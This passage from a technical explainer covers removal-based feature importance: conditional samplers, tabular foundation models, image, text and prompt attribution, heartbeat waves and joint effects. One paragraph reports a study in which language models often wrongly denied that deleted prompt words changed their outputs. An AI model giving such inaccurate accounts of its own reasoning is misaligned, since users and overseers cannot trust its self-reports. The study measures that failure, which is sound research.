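At (0.1, 0.1), x1 could hardly have taken any other value, but the residual method gives it a score fifty times too high. At (2, 2), the score is too low. These errors cancel in the average because x2² has a mean of 1, so the global score is exactly right. A method that has worked well for global scores may therefore be unsuitable for local ones.

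The mean squared error of the local scores is the average of (x2² − 1)², which is 2. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that uses the same replacement distribution for every instance can achieve a lower error in this example. Gaussian and copula models have the same problem because x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, so both models treat them as independent and draw from the marginal distribution.

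Some common checks would also miss the error. No regression can predict x1 from x2, so an analyst who looked only at predictability would conclude that the features are unrelated. Checking whether the sampler's 90% intervals contain 90% of actual values would also miss it, because the pooled residuals pass that test over the whole dataset. The likelihood of held-out values would reveal the problem, since a sampler that adjusts its spread gives them a higher probability on average.

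### More features and other kinds of dependence

Wang and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 unrelated noise features to each of the five designs. This doesn't change the correct scores of x1, but ARF's errors rose sharply while DR-BART's stayed much more stable. ARF estimates the joint distribution, so it has to model the noise features as well. DR-BART's density estimates also became less accurate when Orlandi and colleagues added 14 irrelevant features to a simulation of their own, though its uncertainty bands widened accordingly.

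Wang and colleagues also repeated a simulation that Molnar and colleagues designed to test the subgroup method. It has 16 settings, which combine 300 or 3,000 instances, 10 or 90 features, and four ways for x1 to depend on the other features. The table shows the errors with 3,000 instances and 10 features.

| How x1 depends on the others | DR-BART | ARF | Subgroups | Residuals | Marginal permutation |
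|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.21 | 15.7 | 0.22 | 10.9 | 0.21 |
| Linearly on one feature | 5.59 | 31.9 | 7.19 | 18.8 | 313 |
| Linearly on nine features | 125 | 1,029 | 2,743 | 639 | 6,856 |
| Jumps with the signs of two features | 3.86 | 197 | 0.74 | 59.0 | 1,588 |

Over all 16 settings, DR-BART had a mean rank of 2.3 and subgroups had 2.8. Subgroups ranked first in all four settings with jumps, which a tree can reproduce in a few splits. DR-BART ranked first whenever there were nine linear influences, which would require a tree with a huge number of groups. Even so, a mean squared error of 125 means a typical error of about 11, and the average score in that setting is only 20, so an analyst shouldn't treat individual scores as exact even when they come from the best available sampler.

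DR-BART is also slow. On credit records of about 102,000 borrowers, it took two and a half hours per feature for each fold and used 42 gigabytes of memory, while marginal permutation took a minute and a half. On a dataset of 1,000 borrowers with 60 features, DR-BART took 37 seconds per feature. Fitting accounts for most of this computation, and an analyst can reuse the fitted sampler for later explanations.

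### Intervals for a score

The posterior draws also give a measure of uncertainty. The analyst computes one score with each version of m and s instead of mixing the versions. The middle 90% of these scores form a 90% credible interval.

Wang and colleagues checked how often such intervals contained the correct score, using the instances where x1 affects the model. The 90% intervals contained it for 91% to 98% of instances, depending on the design. The 95% intervals contained it for 96% to 99% in four designs but only 93% in the unequal-variance design, mainly because of misses in the tails, where there are few cases to learn from. The 50% intervals were too wide and contained it for 52% to 69% of instances. These are averages over many instances, so an interval for one unusual instance can be much less reliable. The intervals account only for uncertainty about the conditional distribution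 and treat the predictive model as fixed.

### How sampler error carries into the score

LUCID's stability theorem limits how far a wrong distribution can move the score. Let p be the sampler's distribution for an instance and q the true one. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of values. If the loss can never exceed C, then

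|score with p − score with q| ≤ 2C × TV(p, q).

The two scores average the same losses with different weights. The weights differ by 2 × TV in total, and each difference multiplies a loss of at most C, so the scores differ by at most 2C × TV. If the loss is never negative, the bound holds without the factor of 2, because the total increase in weight on some values equals the total decrease on others.

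Suppose a sampler estimates that 75% of borrowers with high debt have missed a payment, when the true share is 80%. This is an ordinary error for a sample of 50. TV is 0.05 and the largest squared loss is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, so the tighter bound on the change in score is 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. For a borrower with a missed payment, the score rises by this full amount, from 0.0180 to 0.0225, an error of 25%. For a borrower with a clean record, it falls by the same amount, from 0.0720 to 0.0675, an error of 6%. The theorem limits only the absolute error, so small scores can still have large relative errors.

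The theorem implies that, on average over instances, the scores converge to the correct ones at least as fast as the sampler converges to the true distribution. A global score's error is never larger than the root mean squared error of the local scores, and the unequal-variance design shows that it can be smaller.

The loss must have an upper limit, which rules out log loss unless the probabilities stay above some positive minimum. Squared loss has an upper limit if the model's outputs are bounded, as they are for a classifier or a random forest. The outputs are unbounded if the model returns a normally distributed x1, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most of the artificial designs above.

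Orlandi and colleagues prove a slow rate of convergence for DR-BART. With a smooth distribution that depends on one other feature, halving the guaranteed error takes about 64 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. With nine relevant features, it takes about 260,000 times as much. Errors often shrink faster in practice. The proof also requires the conditional density to stay above a positive minimum everywhere, which excludes data with impossible combinations of features, where the choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters most.

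### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model can provide a conditional distribution without any fitting. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a table of past cases and the new cases as input and makes its predictions in a single pass. To use it as a sampler, the analyst makes the removed feature the target. TabPFN divides the target's range into bins and gives each bin a probability, so the analyst can draw a bin according to these probabilities and then a value within it. A similar model, TabICL, gives quantiles, so the analyst can draw a value by picking a random percentile.

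*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) found that these distributions are accurate. It compared two versions of TabPFN and one of TabICL with a wide range of other density estimators on 39 real datasets. With 1,000 training cases, one of the three foundation models gave the best density estimates on 36 datasets. With 20,000 cases, one of them was best on 12 of the 16 datasets that were large enough. On a catalogue of galaxies, TabPFN trained on 50,000 cases beat every other method trained on 500,000, and took 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

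TabICL ranked lower on measures that need a smooth density than on one that uses its quantiles directly. This matters little for a sampler, which can draw from the quantiles without converting them to a smooth density.

TabPFN also had weaknesses in the benchmark. With 5,000 or more cases, its probabilities were less well calibrated than those of neural networks trained for each dataset. Both versions of TabPFN ran out of memory on a table with 20,000 rows and 384 features. On one dataset with an almost discrete target, a neural network trained for that dataset still beat TabPFN with 20,000 cases. Many columns in real tables, such as ages in whole years or rounded incomes, are also almost discrete.

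The benchmark did not include DR-BART, and Wang and colleagues did not test a foundation model, so there is no direct comparison of DR-BART and foundation models as samplers for local scores. ExplainerPFN, Fonseca and Stoyanovich's method based on TabPFN, predicts Shapley values directly and can't supply substitute values.

### Predicting the output instead of sampling the feature

An analyst who needs only the marginalised prediction can replace the sampler with the kind of surrogate described earlier, a regression that predicts the model's outputs from the other features. Of the 50 borrowers with high debt, 40 have a prediction of 0.9 and 10 have 0.6, so the regression returns the average, 0.84.

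From 0.84, the analyst can compute the loss of the average and LUCID's displacement, but not the average of the losses, which also depends on how much the predictions vary. An estimate of the whole distribution of the outputs would be enough to compute the average loss. The regression also has to be redone for every new model, while a sampler works with any model that uses the same features.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) compared sampling with regression. Computing Shapley values requires the model's expected output for every coalition, or subset of features that the analyst treats as known. The study therefore tests the estimation of conditional expectations in general, and only a small part of it concerns the case where a single feature is missing.

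Their simulation used eight normal features, with correlations between neighbours from 0 to 0.9. They trained a smooth model with interactions on 1,000 cases and explained its predictions for 250 others. Gaussian and copula samplers were the most accurate, as expected for Gaussian data, but did notably worse on skewed data. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods and also beat the more flexible samplers when correlations were 0.5 or higher.

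The correct values are unknown for the five real datasets, so Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated expectation, averaged over coalitions and test cases. Even a perfect estimate has some error on this measure, but every method's error includes that same amount.

| Dataset | Model explained | Marginal replacement | Best method without TabPFN | Best TabPFN version |
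|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | Smooth | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, 8 features | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | Smooth | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census records) | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN performed best, by a narrow margin, on the three smooth models. On the abalone data with eight features it took 4 minutes, against about 12 hours for the best earlier method, although only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. Olsen and Christensen describe its results for the two tree-based models as slightly worse than the best. That description fits the census data but understates the gap on the wine data, where TabPFN improved on marginal replacement by only about a fifth as much as separate random forests did.

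A random forest's output jumps from one value to another, so a method that predicts smooth curves approximates it poorly. Olsen and Christensen therefore advise using a regression of the same type as the model being explained. A sampler avoids this problem because it runs the model itself and only has to estimate the feature's distribution.

TabPFN was far less accurate when it was given the full table once, with the removed features marked as missing. Errors on the abalone data were between 5 and 8 for most versions, and this approach was also slower on the census data. TabPFN accepts missing values, but its training data probably contained few tables with entirely blank columns.

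Removing one feature at a time takes far less computation than computing Shapley values by any of these methods. The census data have 14 features and therefore 16,384 coalitions, which took TabPFN about three days at its slower, more accurate setting. At the same speed, the 14 regressions for single-feature scores would take less than four minutes.

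## Removing pixels, words and time steps

A borrower's payment record is informative on its own, but a single pixel in a photograph or a single reading in a heartbeat recording gives a classifier almost no information beyond what the neighbouring pixels or readings provide. To explain a prediction about an image, a text or a time series, the analyst has to remove larger pieces, such as patches of pixels, phrases or whole waves of a heartbeat. The substitutes have to come from a model that can generate images, text or signals.

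### Why single pixels score so little

Suppose a model outputs the average brightness of 100 pixels. Each pixel has a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.95. Replacing one pixel changes the output by a hundredth of the change in that pixel. With squared loss, a prediction reference and marginal replacement, a pixel's average score is therefore 2 × (1/100)² = 0.0002. Conditional replacement lowers this to about 0.00001, because the other 99 pixels nearly determine the missing one.

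The 100 single-pixel scores add up to 0.001. If the rest of the image reveals nothing about these pixels, removing all 100 together gives an average score of 1.9, almost 1,900 times that sum.

Zintgraf and colleagues expected that removing a single pixel from a photograph would not affect its classification, but they measured a small effect, which was largest for the sensitive pixels. Single-pixel scores are still hard to use, because the researchers could make little sense of which pixels counted for a class and which counted against it.

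### Prediction difference analysis for images

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, prediction difference analysis, works on patches:

1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and the 14 × 14 square around it, which leaves a frame two pixels wide.
2. Draw ten substitutes for the patch from a normal distribution, conditional on the pixels in the frame.
3. Paste each substitute into the image, run the classifier, and average the ten probabilities of the class of interest.
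4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.
5. Slide the patch along by one pixel and repeat until it has covered the image.

A pixel's score is the average score of all the patches that contain it. In the resulting map, positive regions are evidence for the class and negative regions are evidence against it.

The sampler simplifies by assuming that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in an image, so one distribution can serve every position. For comparison, the researchers also tried marginal replacement, which copies the patch at the same position from other images. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal replacement gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. Conditional maps concentrated more on the object, though the researchers judged this by eye on a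 small set of images.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), who adapted the method to text in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object to the original's normal distribution because real pixels don't follow it. A frame two pixels wide also gives little information about whether the gap held an eye or plain fur.

The analyst must also choose which output to explain. A class's final probability can fall because the evidence for it has weakened or because a rival class has become more likely. Zintgraf and colleagues explained a network's predictions for a photograph of an elephant, where the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the raw class scores, from which the network computes its probabilities, looked alike across the three classes, but the maps for the probabilities differed and showed that the network used the ears to distinguish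 the three.

A 10 × 10 patch fits in 46,225 positions on a 224 × 224 image, so trying ten substitutes at each one takes about 462,000 model runs. In 2017 this took 20 to 70 minutes per image on a graphics processor, depending on the network.

Small images take much less computation. The PredDiff experiments on handwritten digits replaced each 4 × 4 patch with 600 substitutes taken from training images, and needed less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. If the patches don't overlap, a digit of 28 × 28 pixels contains 49 of them, which requires 29,400 model runs. The maps highlighted the characteristic empty space in a 4 and a 5.

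### When several parts give the same evidence

Removing one patch at a time fails when another part of the image is enough for the same prediction. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) shows this with a photograph of two zebras. Gu and Tresp removed a zebra's head, and then parts of a body, and ran five well-known classifiers on each version. The probability of "zebra" changed by less than 0.01 each time. They call such a classifier saturated.

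The simplest example is a model that outputs the largest of three features, each 0 or 1. For the instance (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. Removing either of the first two features changes nothing because the other is still 1. All three features score zero, even though the first two are the only reason for the output.

Contextual prediction difference analysis keeps one feature, removes all the others, and divides the resulting fall in the prediction equally among the removed features. If only the first or only the second feature remains, the output stays at 1, so there is no fall to divide. If only the third remains, Gu and Tresp calculate a fall of 1 by setting the removed features to zero, so the first two features get 0.5 each and the third gets 0. Their formula instead averages over the values that the removed features could have taken. If these values are equally likely, the scores are 0.125,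 0.125 and 0, which gives the same ranking.

The sharing step gives each feature a final score equal to the sum of all the falls minus its own, divided by the number of other features. The ranking therefore depends only on how confident the classifier is when it has each feature alone. For photographs, Gu and Tresp enlarge each patch to full size and classify it, without drawing substitutes. On the network VGG16 this took 43 seconds per image, compared with 87 minutes for the original method.

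This method tests whether a patch is enough for a prediction, while a removal score measures how much the prediction depends on the patch. A patch of stripes may be enough for "zebra" but unnecessary, because the photograph has other stripes. An enlarged patch is also an unusual input. Gu and Tresp advise against the method for networks trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits, and say that it works best when a classifier is insensitive to an object's size and position.

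Part of the saturation arises because Gu and Tresp subtract probabilities rather than log-odds. When they removed the zebra's head, VGG16's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995, a drop of only 0.0004 in probability but roughly 2 in log-odds to base 2. The scale doesn't explain all of it, because Gu and Tresp still found saturation in some networks when they repeated the analysis with raw class scores. Removing both zebras together would reveal the evidence they share, but the analyst would have to choose which regions to group.

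### Grey patches, whole objects and inpainting

Square patches cut across objects. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) instead divides the image into superpixels, connected regions of similar colour. It repeats this with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 regions and averages the five maps, which takes 62 model runs and about 5 seconds. In a photograph of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog had little effect.

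One method erases a region by filling it with colours typical of the image's border, which usually shows background. This works well for an object in front of a plain background, but less well when the object touches the edge. The fill also leaves a flat patch with the outline of the erased object, such as a dog. The method sets negative scores to zero, so its maps can't show evidence against a class.

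Grey, blurred or noisy patches have a similar fault, because a classifier may react to the patch as well as to the missing content. An inpainter, a generative model that fills a gap with plausible image content, mostly avoids this problem. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built one into three existing explanation methods. In all three, the altered images were more plausible, the maps were more accurate on three measures, and the results depended less on the settings. The findings held for two pairs of classifiers and inpainters, one trained on objects and one on places.

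An inpainter samples the missing pixels conditional on the rest of the image, which affects the scores. If the gap covers a dog's ear, a good inpainter will probably paint another ear, and the original ear will score close to zero. Agarwal and Nguyen's approach also draws only one fill per gap, which *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) lists as a limitation. A marginalised prediction requires drawing several fills and averaging the outputs.

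Some inpainters are designed to generate a particular kind of content. According to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers in medical imaging have used them to replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The change in the prediction is then the difference between the prediction for this patient and the prediction for a healthy one. Doctors often want to know this difference, but the prediction with healthy tissue isn't the same as the prediction with the region unknown, since the surroundings of a lesion may suggest disease.

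### Words and masked language models

In text, the analyst can delete a word or replace it with a neutral symbol. Harbecke and Alt (2020) argue in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that both methods often produce ungrammatical or invalid text, so they sample likely replacements from a language model. In the same year, Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalisation, which weights every plausible replacement by its probability.

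The weights come from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The analyst hides one word, gets BERT's probability for each candidate replacement, runs the classifier with each candidate in the gap, and takes the weighted average of the predictions. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000. The word's score is the difference in log-odds between the original prediction and the average.

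In one of their examples, a classifier gives the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank symbol lowers the probability to 0.890, a log-odds score of 2.53, even though the comma should hardly matter. The table shows the calculation with BERT's candidates and assumes that the comma has all the probability not assigned to the two other words.

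| Word in place of the comma | Probability from BERT | Predicted probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| the comma itself | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| a | 0.009 | 0.977 |
| not | 0.002 | 0.457 |

The weighted average is 0.978 and the score is only 0.07. The word "not" would have changed the prediction a great deal, but it is so unlikely here that it has little effect on the average. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the blank symbol.

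Pham and colleagues reproduced these experiments and found that the original test favours input marginalisation, because both replace words with BERT's suggestions. On four other kinds of test, they found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deleting the word. One reason is that classifiers lose very little accuracy when a single word is missing, so deletion does less harm than its critics feared.

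Their other objection concerns predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. If q is the probability of the original word, then

original prediction − average prediction = (1 − q) × (original prediction − average over the other words).

For any classifier, the difference can't exceed 1 − q, which is 0.0003 for "hot". When Pham and colleagues gave the classifier random weights, words with q close to 1 still scored near zero.

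They conclude that the method is unfaithful to the classifier. But conditional replacement should give "hot" a score near zero here, because the word adds almost nothing to "air balloons". Removing a fixed phrase as a unit avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues extended their formula to several words at once, drawing each replacement based on the ones already chosen.

### Prompts for large language models

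A large language model writes an answer of many words, so there is no single class to explain. Researchers now usually measure the log-probability of the model's answer. They feed the answer back in and read off the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), then remove part of the prompt and repeat this with the same answer. The fall in log-probability is the rise in log loss when the model's own answer is treated as the true outcome.

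Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and removing a passage from the prompt lowers only the second, to 0.1. The answer's log-probability falls by log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. Many researchers divide this by the number of tokens, which gives 1 bit per token here. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) does so to score the earlier steps in an AI agent's record of its work. In an answer of 300 tokens, the same change would give 0.01 bits per token, so a passage that supplied one crucial date could appear unimportant unless researchers also report the total.

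The simplest way to remove text is to delete it. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from four models' prompts and written reasoning. In one case, the model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered that probability to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word, at 12.1%.

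They then asked each model whether deleting such a word would change its next word. When it did, the Qwen models wrongly answered no in 31% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, and the Gemma models in 11% to 46%. They also examined prompt words whose deletion changed the whole answer's log-probability by at least 0.1 nats per token (about 0.14 bits). The models denied the influence of 9% to 68% of these. Asking a model which words mattered is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their influence.

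However, deleting a word also moves all the later words one position forward and may leave a broken sentence, and either can affect the model's output. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the shift in positions. When they suppress a word to improve the model's reasoning, they avoid the shift by keeping the word in the text and setting the model's stored record of it to zero. This doesn't remove the word's influence completely, because the stored records of later words in the prompt already contain some of its information.

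A word such as "and" could have a large deletion score but a marginalised score near zero, since the surrounding text usually predicts it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) computes the marginalised score without a separate sampler. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, but Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a distribution that also depends on the later text. A substitute's weight is proportional to its probability given the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the prompt given the earlier words and the substitute.

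Suppose a prompt begins "The police officer walked", and the only possible substitute for "police" is "young". After "The", the model gives "police" a probability of 0.2 and "young" 0.8. The rest of the prompt has a probability of 0.03 after "The police" and 0.0025 after "The young". Multiplying each word's probability by that of the rest of the prompt gives 0.006 and 0.002, which normalise to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the model's answer has a probability of 0.10 with "police" and 0.02 with "young", the marginalised probability is 0.08. The score of "police", using the loss of the average with conditional replacement, is therefore log₂(0.10/0.08) = 0.32 bits.

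Shilpika and colleagues scored seven prompts with eight small models. Tokens that scored near zero were mostly easy to guess from context, as Pham and colleagues also found with BERT. One prompt labelled a text "Passage", which one of the Llama models splits into two tokens. The second token scored below zero because the model gave the ending of "Sentence" a higher probability. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", a garbled answer became coherent. With only seven prompts, these results are illustrations more than general findings.

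This method takes a lot of computing because it tries every vocabulary entry in place of each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries and a prompt of 40 tokens, it needs two million substitutions. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most probable substitutes. They also warn that graphics processors can return slightly different log-probabilities for identical inputs, so very small scores may be numerical noise.

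### Passages that the model already knows

Many users want to know which document an answer came from. Removing whole passages suits this better than removing words, but two kinds of error are common.

A passage can support an answer and still score near zero because the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page of software documentation that correctly describes an old command. The model may have learned the command in training, in which case removing the page changes nothing. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

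To test this, they compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after the model was trained on some of the same material. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the agreement between the before and after rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places carry the most weight. Two random rankings of six passages, the number in their benchmark, would score about 0.33. The attribution scores therefore depend heavily on what the model already knows, and a low one doesn't show that a passage is irrelevant.

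The opposite error comes from scoring the exact wording. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that when a sentence is removed from the prompt, the model may make the same point in different words. The original wording then becomes much less likely, so the removed sentence gets a high score even though the content of the answer hasn't changed. An analyst can check for this by having the model write a new answer without the sentence and comparing it with the original answer.

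Long prompts also require more computation, since scoring n tokens takes n extra runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce this computation by making removal gradual. They give each token a value from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), which controls how strongly the model's attention mechanism masks it. Standard training software can compute the effect of a small change in each value in a single pass. The full effect of removal also depends on how the output curves as a value changes, which they estimate by changing all the values together in random directions.

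The number of runs then depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the prompt. For an error of ε, it grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method of this general kind can do better. The guarantee assumes that the curvature effects shrink quickly, which they confirmed on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't score a model available only through a company's website.

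### Heartbeats and other time series

A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a series of waves. The P wave comes from the upper chambers of the heart, the tall QRS spike from the main pumping chambers, and the T wave from their recovery. Two readings with the same voltage can belong to different waves and mean different things, so a score for a single reading is of little use. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore use whole waves as features in *GRAIL*. To remove a wave, the method takes four steps:

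1. Describe the wave with a few numbers, such as its level, trend, scale and peak.
2. Replace these numbers with draws from a reference group, by default normal heartbeats.
3. Generate a new wave that fits the numbers. The generator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and it makes the new wave join the signal on either side.
4. Run the classifier on the altered heartbeat, and average its log-odds over many draws.

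The generator is conditional in a narrower sense than the samplers for tables. The new wave fits its own edges, but its height and shape don't depend on the patient's other waves, so the method is closer to marginal replacement with smooth joins. Menadjiev and colleagues also tried drawing a wave's missing numbers conditional on any that remained. The scores of whole waves stayed exactly the same, because removing a wave removes all its numbers and leaves none to condition on.

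GRAIL removes waves in many combinations and averages their contributions, using a variant of the Shapley value for grouped features. An analyst who wants only a local importance score could use the same generator to remove each wave once.

Age and sex can also be features, and their contributions are on the same scale as those of the waves. In 40 predictions of left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the main pumping chamber, age contributed an average of 1.66 in log-odds. The QRS spike, which doctors mainly use for this diagnosis, contributed 1.43, and sex contributed 0.24. A map of the signal alone would not have shown how much the model relied on age.

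To test the scores, Menadjiev and colleagues removed features and checked whether removing the highest-scoring ones affected the model most. They did this both with their own generator and with a simpler removal rule that doesn't produce realistic signals. The table gives the rank correlations for GRAIL and for KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values.

| Data | GRAIL, generated waves | KernelSHAP, generated waves | GRAIL, simpler removal | KernelSHAP, simpler removal |
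|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | −0.227 | −0.184 | 0.491 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.478 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.405 |

Each method performs better when the test removes features in a way that resembles its own. Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL still performs best on real data under the simpler rule, but KernelSHAP does better on all three real datasets shown here. The gap is much smaller for heartbeats than for artificial signals, so the choice of removal rule seems to matter less for heartbeats.

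The full method takes about 18 seconds to explain each heartbeat. A second network, trained to predict the scores, is about a thousand times faster, but its correlation on heartbeats was 0.556, while the full method's was 0.872 in the same comparison.

The generator is less accurate than these results suggest. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether real readings fell within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The actual share differed from the expected share by as much as 23 to 40 percentage points, depending on the data, and the fit was poor even where GRAIL's correlations were highest. A high score on a removal test therefore doesn't show that a generator's substitutes are realistic, so the generator also needs to be tested directly on held-out signals.

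## Features that overlap or interact: removing groups

Removing one feature at a time measures only what that feature adds to the others. If two features carry the same information, both can score near zero even though the prediction depends heavily on that information. Removing them together avoids this, but the analyst then has to choose the groups and work out what the joint score includes.

### Two features with the same information

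For the borrower with a missed payment and high debt who defaulted, conditional replacement and the loss of the average give these scores under log loss:

| Removed | Marginalised prediction | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.84 | 0.100 |
| High debt | 0.82 | 0.134 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.819 |

The two single scores add up to 0.234 bits, less than a third of the joint score. Removing the debt first lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.82 and raises the loss by 0.134 bits. Removing the payment record as well lowers the prediction from 0.82 to 0.51 and raises the loss by another 0.685 bits, compared with only 0.100 bits when the lender still knows the debt.

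Most of the gap comes from the correlation between the features. If the two features were independent and half of all borrowers still had each one, the single scores would be 0.263 and 0.363 bits and the joint score would be 0.778 bits. The gap would shrink from 0.585 to 0.152 bits.

Overlap can hide a useful feature in real data too. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* describes a model that predicts wine quality from ten chemical measurements. Refitting the model without citric acidity hardly changed its accuracy, yet citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own. It shared most of its contribution with volatile acidity.

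### The OR function

Single-feature scores can also fail when the features are independent. The OR function outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the instance is (1, 1). Replacing either input alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1, as with the earlier model that output the largest of its features. Both inputs therefore score zero, whatever the loss and whether the replacement is marginal or conditional. Removing both lowers the prediction from 1 to an average of 3/4, because three of the four equally likely combinations give 1.

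Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this example to criticise single-feature removal, which they called "myopic". Kononenko had co-written the 2008 paper that proposed the method. They imagined asking someone who knows logic for the value of "something OR 1". The answer is 1 whatever the first value is, so the first value seems irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so does the second. An explanation that calls both values irrelevant is plainly wrong. They instead averaged each feature's contribution over all coalitions of features, which gives each input 1/8.

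Blücher and colleagues reply that the two zeros are correct but do not imply that neither input matters. In their view, an explanation should also include the joint effect of the two inputs, which here is the missing 1/4.

### Splitting a joint removal into three parts

The joint effect comes from an algebraic identity. Let a and b be the instance's values of two features, and let f(a, b) be the prediction with all the remaining features fixed. A′ and B′ are substitutes drawn together, given those remaining features. Then

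f(A′, B′) = f(a, b) + [f(A′, b) − f(a, b)] + [f(a, B′) − f(a, b)] + J,

where J = f(A′, B′) − f(A′, b) − f(a, B′) + f(a, b).

The first bracket is the change from replacing only the first feature, the second is the change from replacing only the second, and J is whatever those two changes fail to explain. Averaging over the draws and subtracting from f(a, b) gives

f(a, b) − E[f(A′, B′)] = main effect of a + main effect of b + joint effect.

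The main effect of a is f(a, b) − E[f(A′, b)], the main effect of b is f(a, b) − E[f(a, B′)], and the joint effect is −E[J].

Removing both features lowers the borrower's predicted probability by 0.9 − 0.51 = 0.39. The main effects are 0.15 for the missed payment and 0.20 for the debt, so the joint effect is 0.04. J is zero whenever a draw leaves either feature unchanged, so only the 40% of draws that change both contribute. For those draws, J = 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 = −0.1.

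The main effect of 0.15 differs from the usual conditional score of 0.9 − 0.84 = 0.06 because the usual score draws payment records that fit the borrower's high debt. The main effect conditions only on features outside the pair, and the loan model has none. If the analyst subtracted the usual scores of 0.06 and 0.08 from 0.39, the remainder would be 0.25, most of it due to overlap. Blücher and colleagues' rule keeps overlap out of the joint effect. If the model is the sum of one term for each feature, J is zero for every draw, however strongly the features are correlated. However, the main effects can pair a substitute A′ with a value b that it never occurs with. Blücher and colleagues accept this as inevitable for strongly correlated features.

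Papers use "joint effect" differently. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), the "full joint effect" of a patch of pixels is the whole change from removing the patch, which would be 0.39 in the loan example. Blücher and colleagues use "joint effect" for only the 0.04.

### Raw and shielded effects

The main effects above are raw, meaning that each measures the removal of one feature while the other stays in place. A shielded main effect measures the removal of a feature when its partner is already missing, and equals the raw main effect plus the joint effect. For the missed payment it is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, the fall from 0.70 to 0.51. Adding the two shielded main effects counts the joint effect twice, so the shielded joint effect is the raw joint effect with its sign reversed.

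For the OR function, the effects are as follows.

| Instance | Raw main effects | Raw joint effect | Shielded main effects | Shielded joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2, 0 | −1/4 | 1/4, −1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/4 |

At (1, 1), the shielded effects are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first calculate the same three numbers. Either input alone raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and so do both together, so the interaction is −1/4. Štrumbelj and Kononenko then divide the interaction equally between the inputs, which gives each 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The two methods therefore differ in whether they share out the interaction or report it separately.

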